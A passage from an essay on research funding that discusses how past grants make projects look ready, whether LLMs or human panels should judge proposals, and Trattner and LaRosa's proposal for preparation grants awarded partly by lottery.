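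Projects look ready partly because of past funding. Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, who compared early-career Dutch researchers just above and just below a funding threshold. The two groups had nearly identical review scores, but over the next eight years those above the threshold received more than twice as much further funding as those below it, partly because those below applied less often. The study did not find that better work done with the first grant explained the gap.

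Requiring a human decision would not stop funders from favouring readiness, because people were making such decisions long before LLMs. Panels also have a practical reason to favour readiness, since reviewers agree more about investigators than about the significance of their projects. A model trained on past awards would probably learn the same preference and apply it to every proposal.

A funder could ask an LLM or a panel to score the worth of a proposal's question separately from the project's readiness, which would at least identify important questions that can't yet compete for funding. But prediction alone can't determine what is important. Trattner and LaRosa draw on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argues that research priorities should come from informed discussion among people who take each other's interests seriously. Experts can establish whether a method works, but that doesn't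 settle whether speakers of a small language deserve more research than they now get.

This is a good reason for people to make the decision, and it would still hold if AI became more accurate. It applies mainly to setting priorities, though, not to reading each application, and it doesn't particularly favour academic reviewers. At the James Lind Alliance, a British organisation that Trattner and LaRosa describe, patients, carers and clinicians choose which unanswered health questions matter most. Researchers still have to meet the usual standards of evidence when they study those questions. A funder could set priorities this way and then use AI to help check whether proposals address them.

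Trattner and LaRosa mainly propose that funders offer limited preparation grants and judge them by how much uncertainty they resolve. The small-language project might receive a year's funding to build a dataset and find a news organisation willing to take part. This differs from a first-stage grant that tests whether an idea works, because the idea can't be tested until the data exist.

Reviewers would still have to decide which unready questions are worth preparing. Preparation can also fail, and feasibility matters to a funder that can tolerate few failures. Small grants would limit the losses, and drawing lots among plausible applicants would avoid false precision. The funder could then compare how many of the prepared projects later won full grants with how many of those that lost the draw did. The difference would show how often a lack of preparation had been holding back work that reviewers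 would otherwise support.
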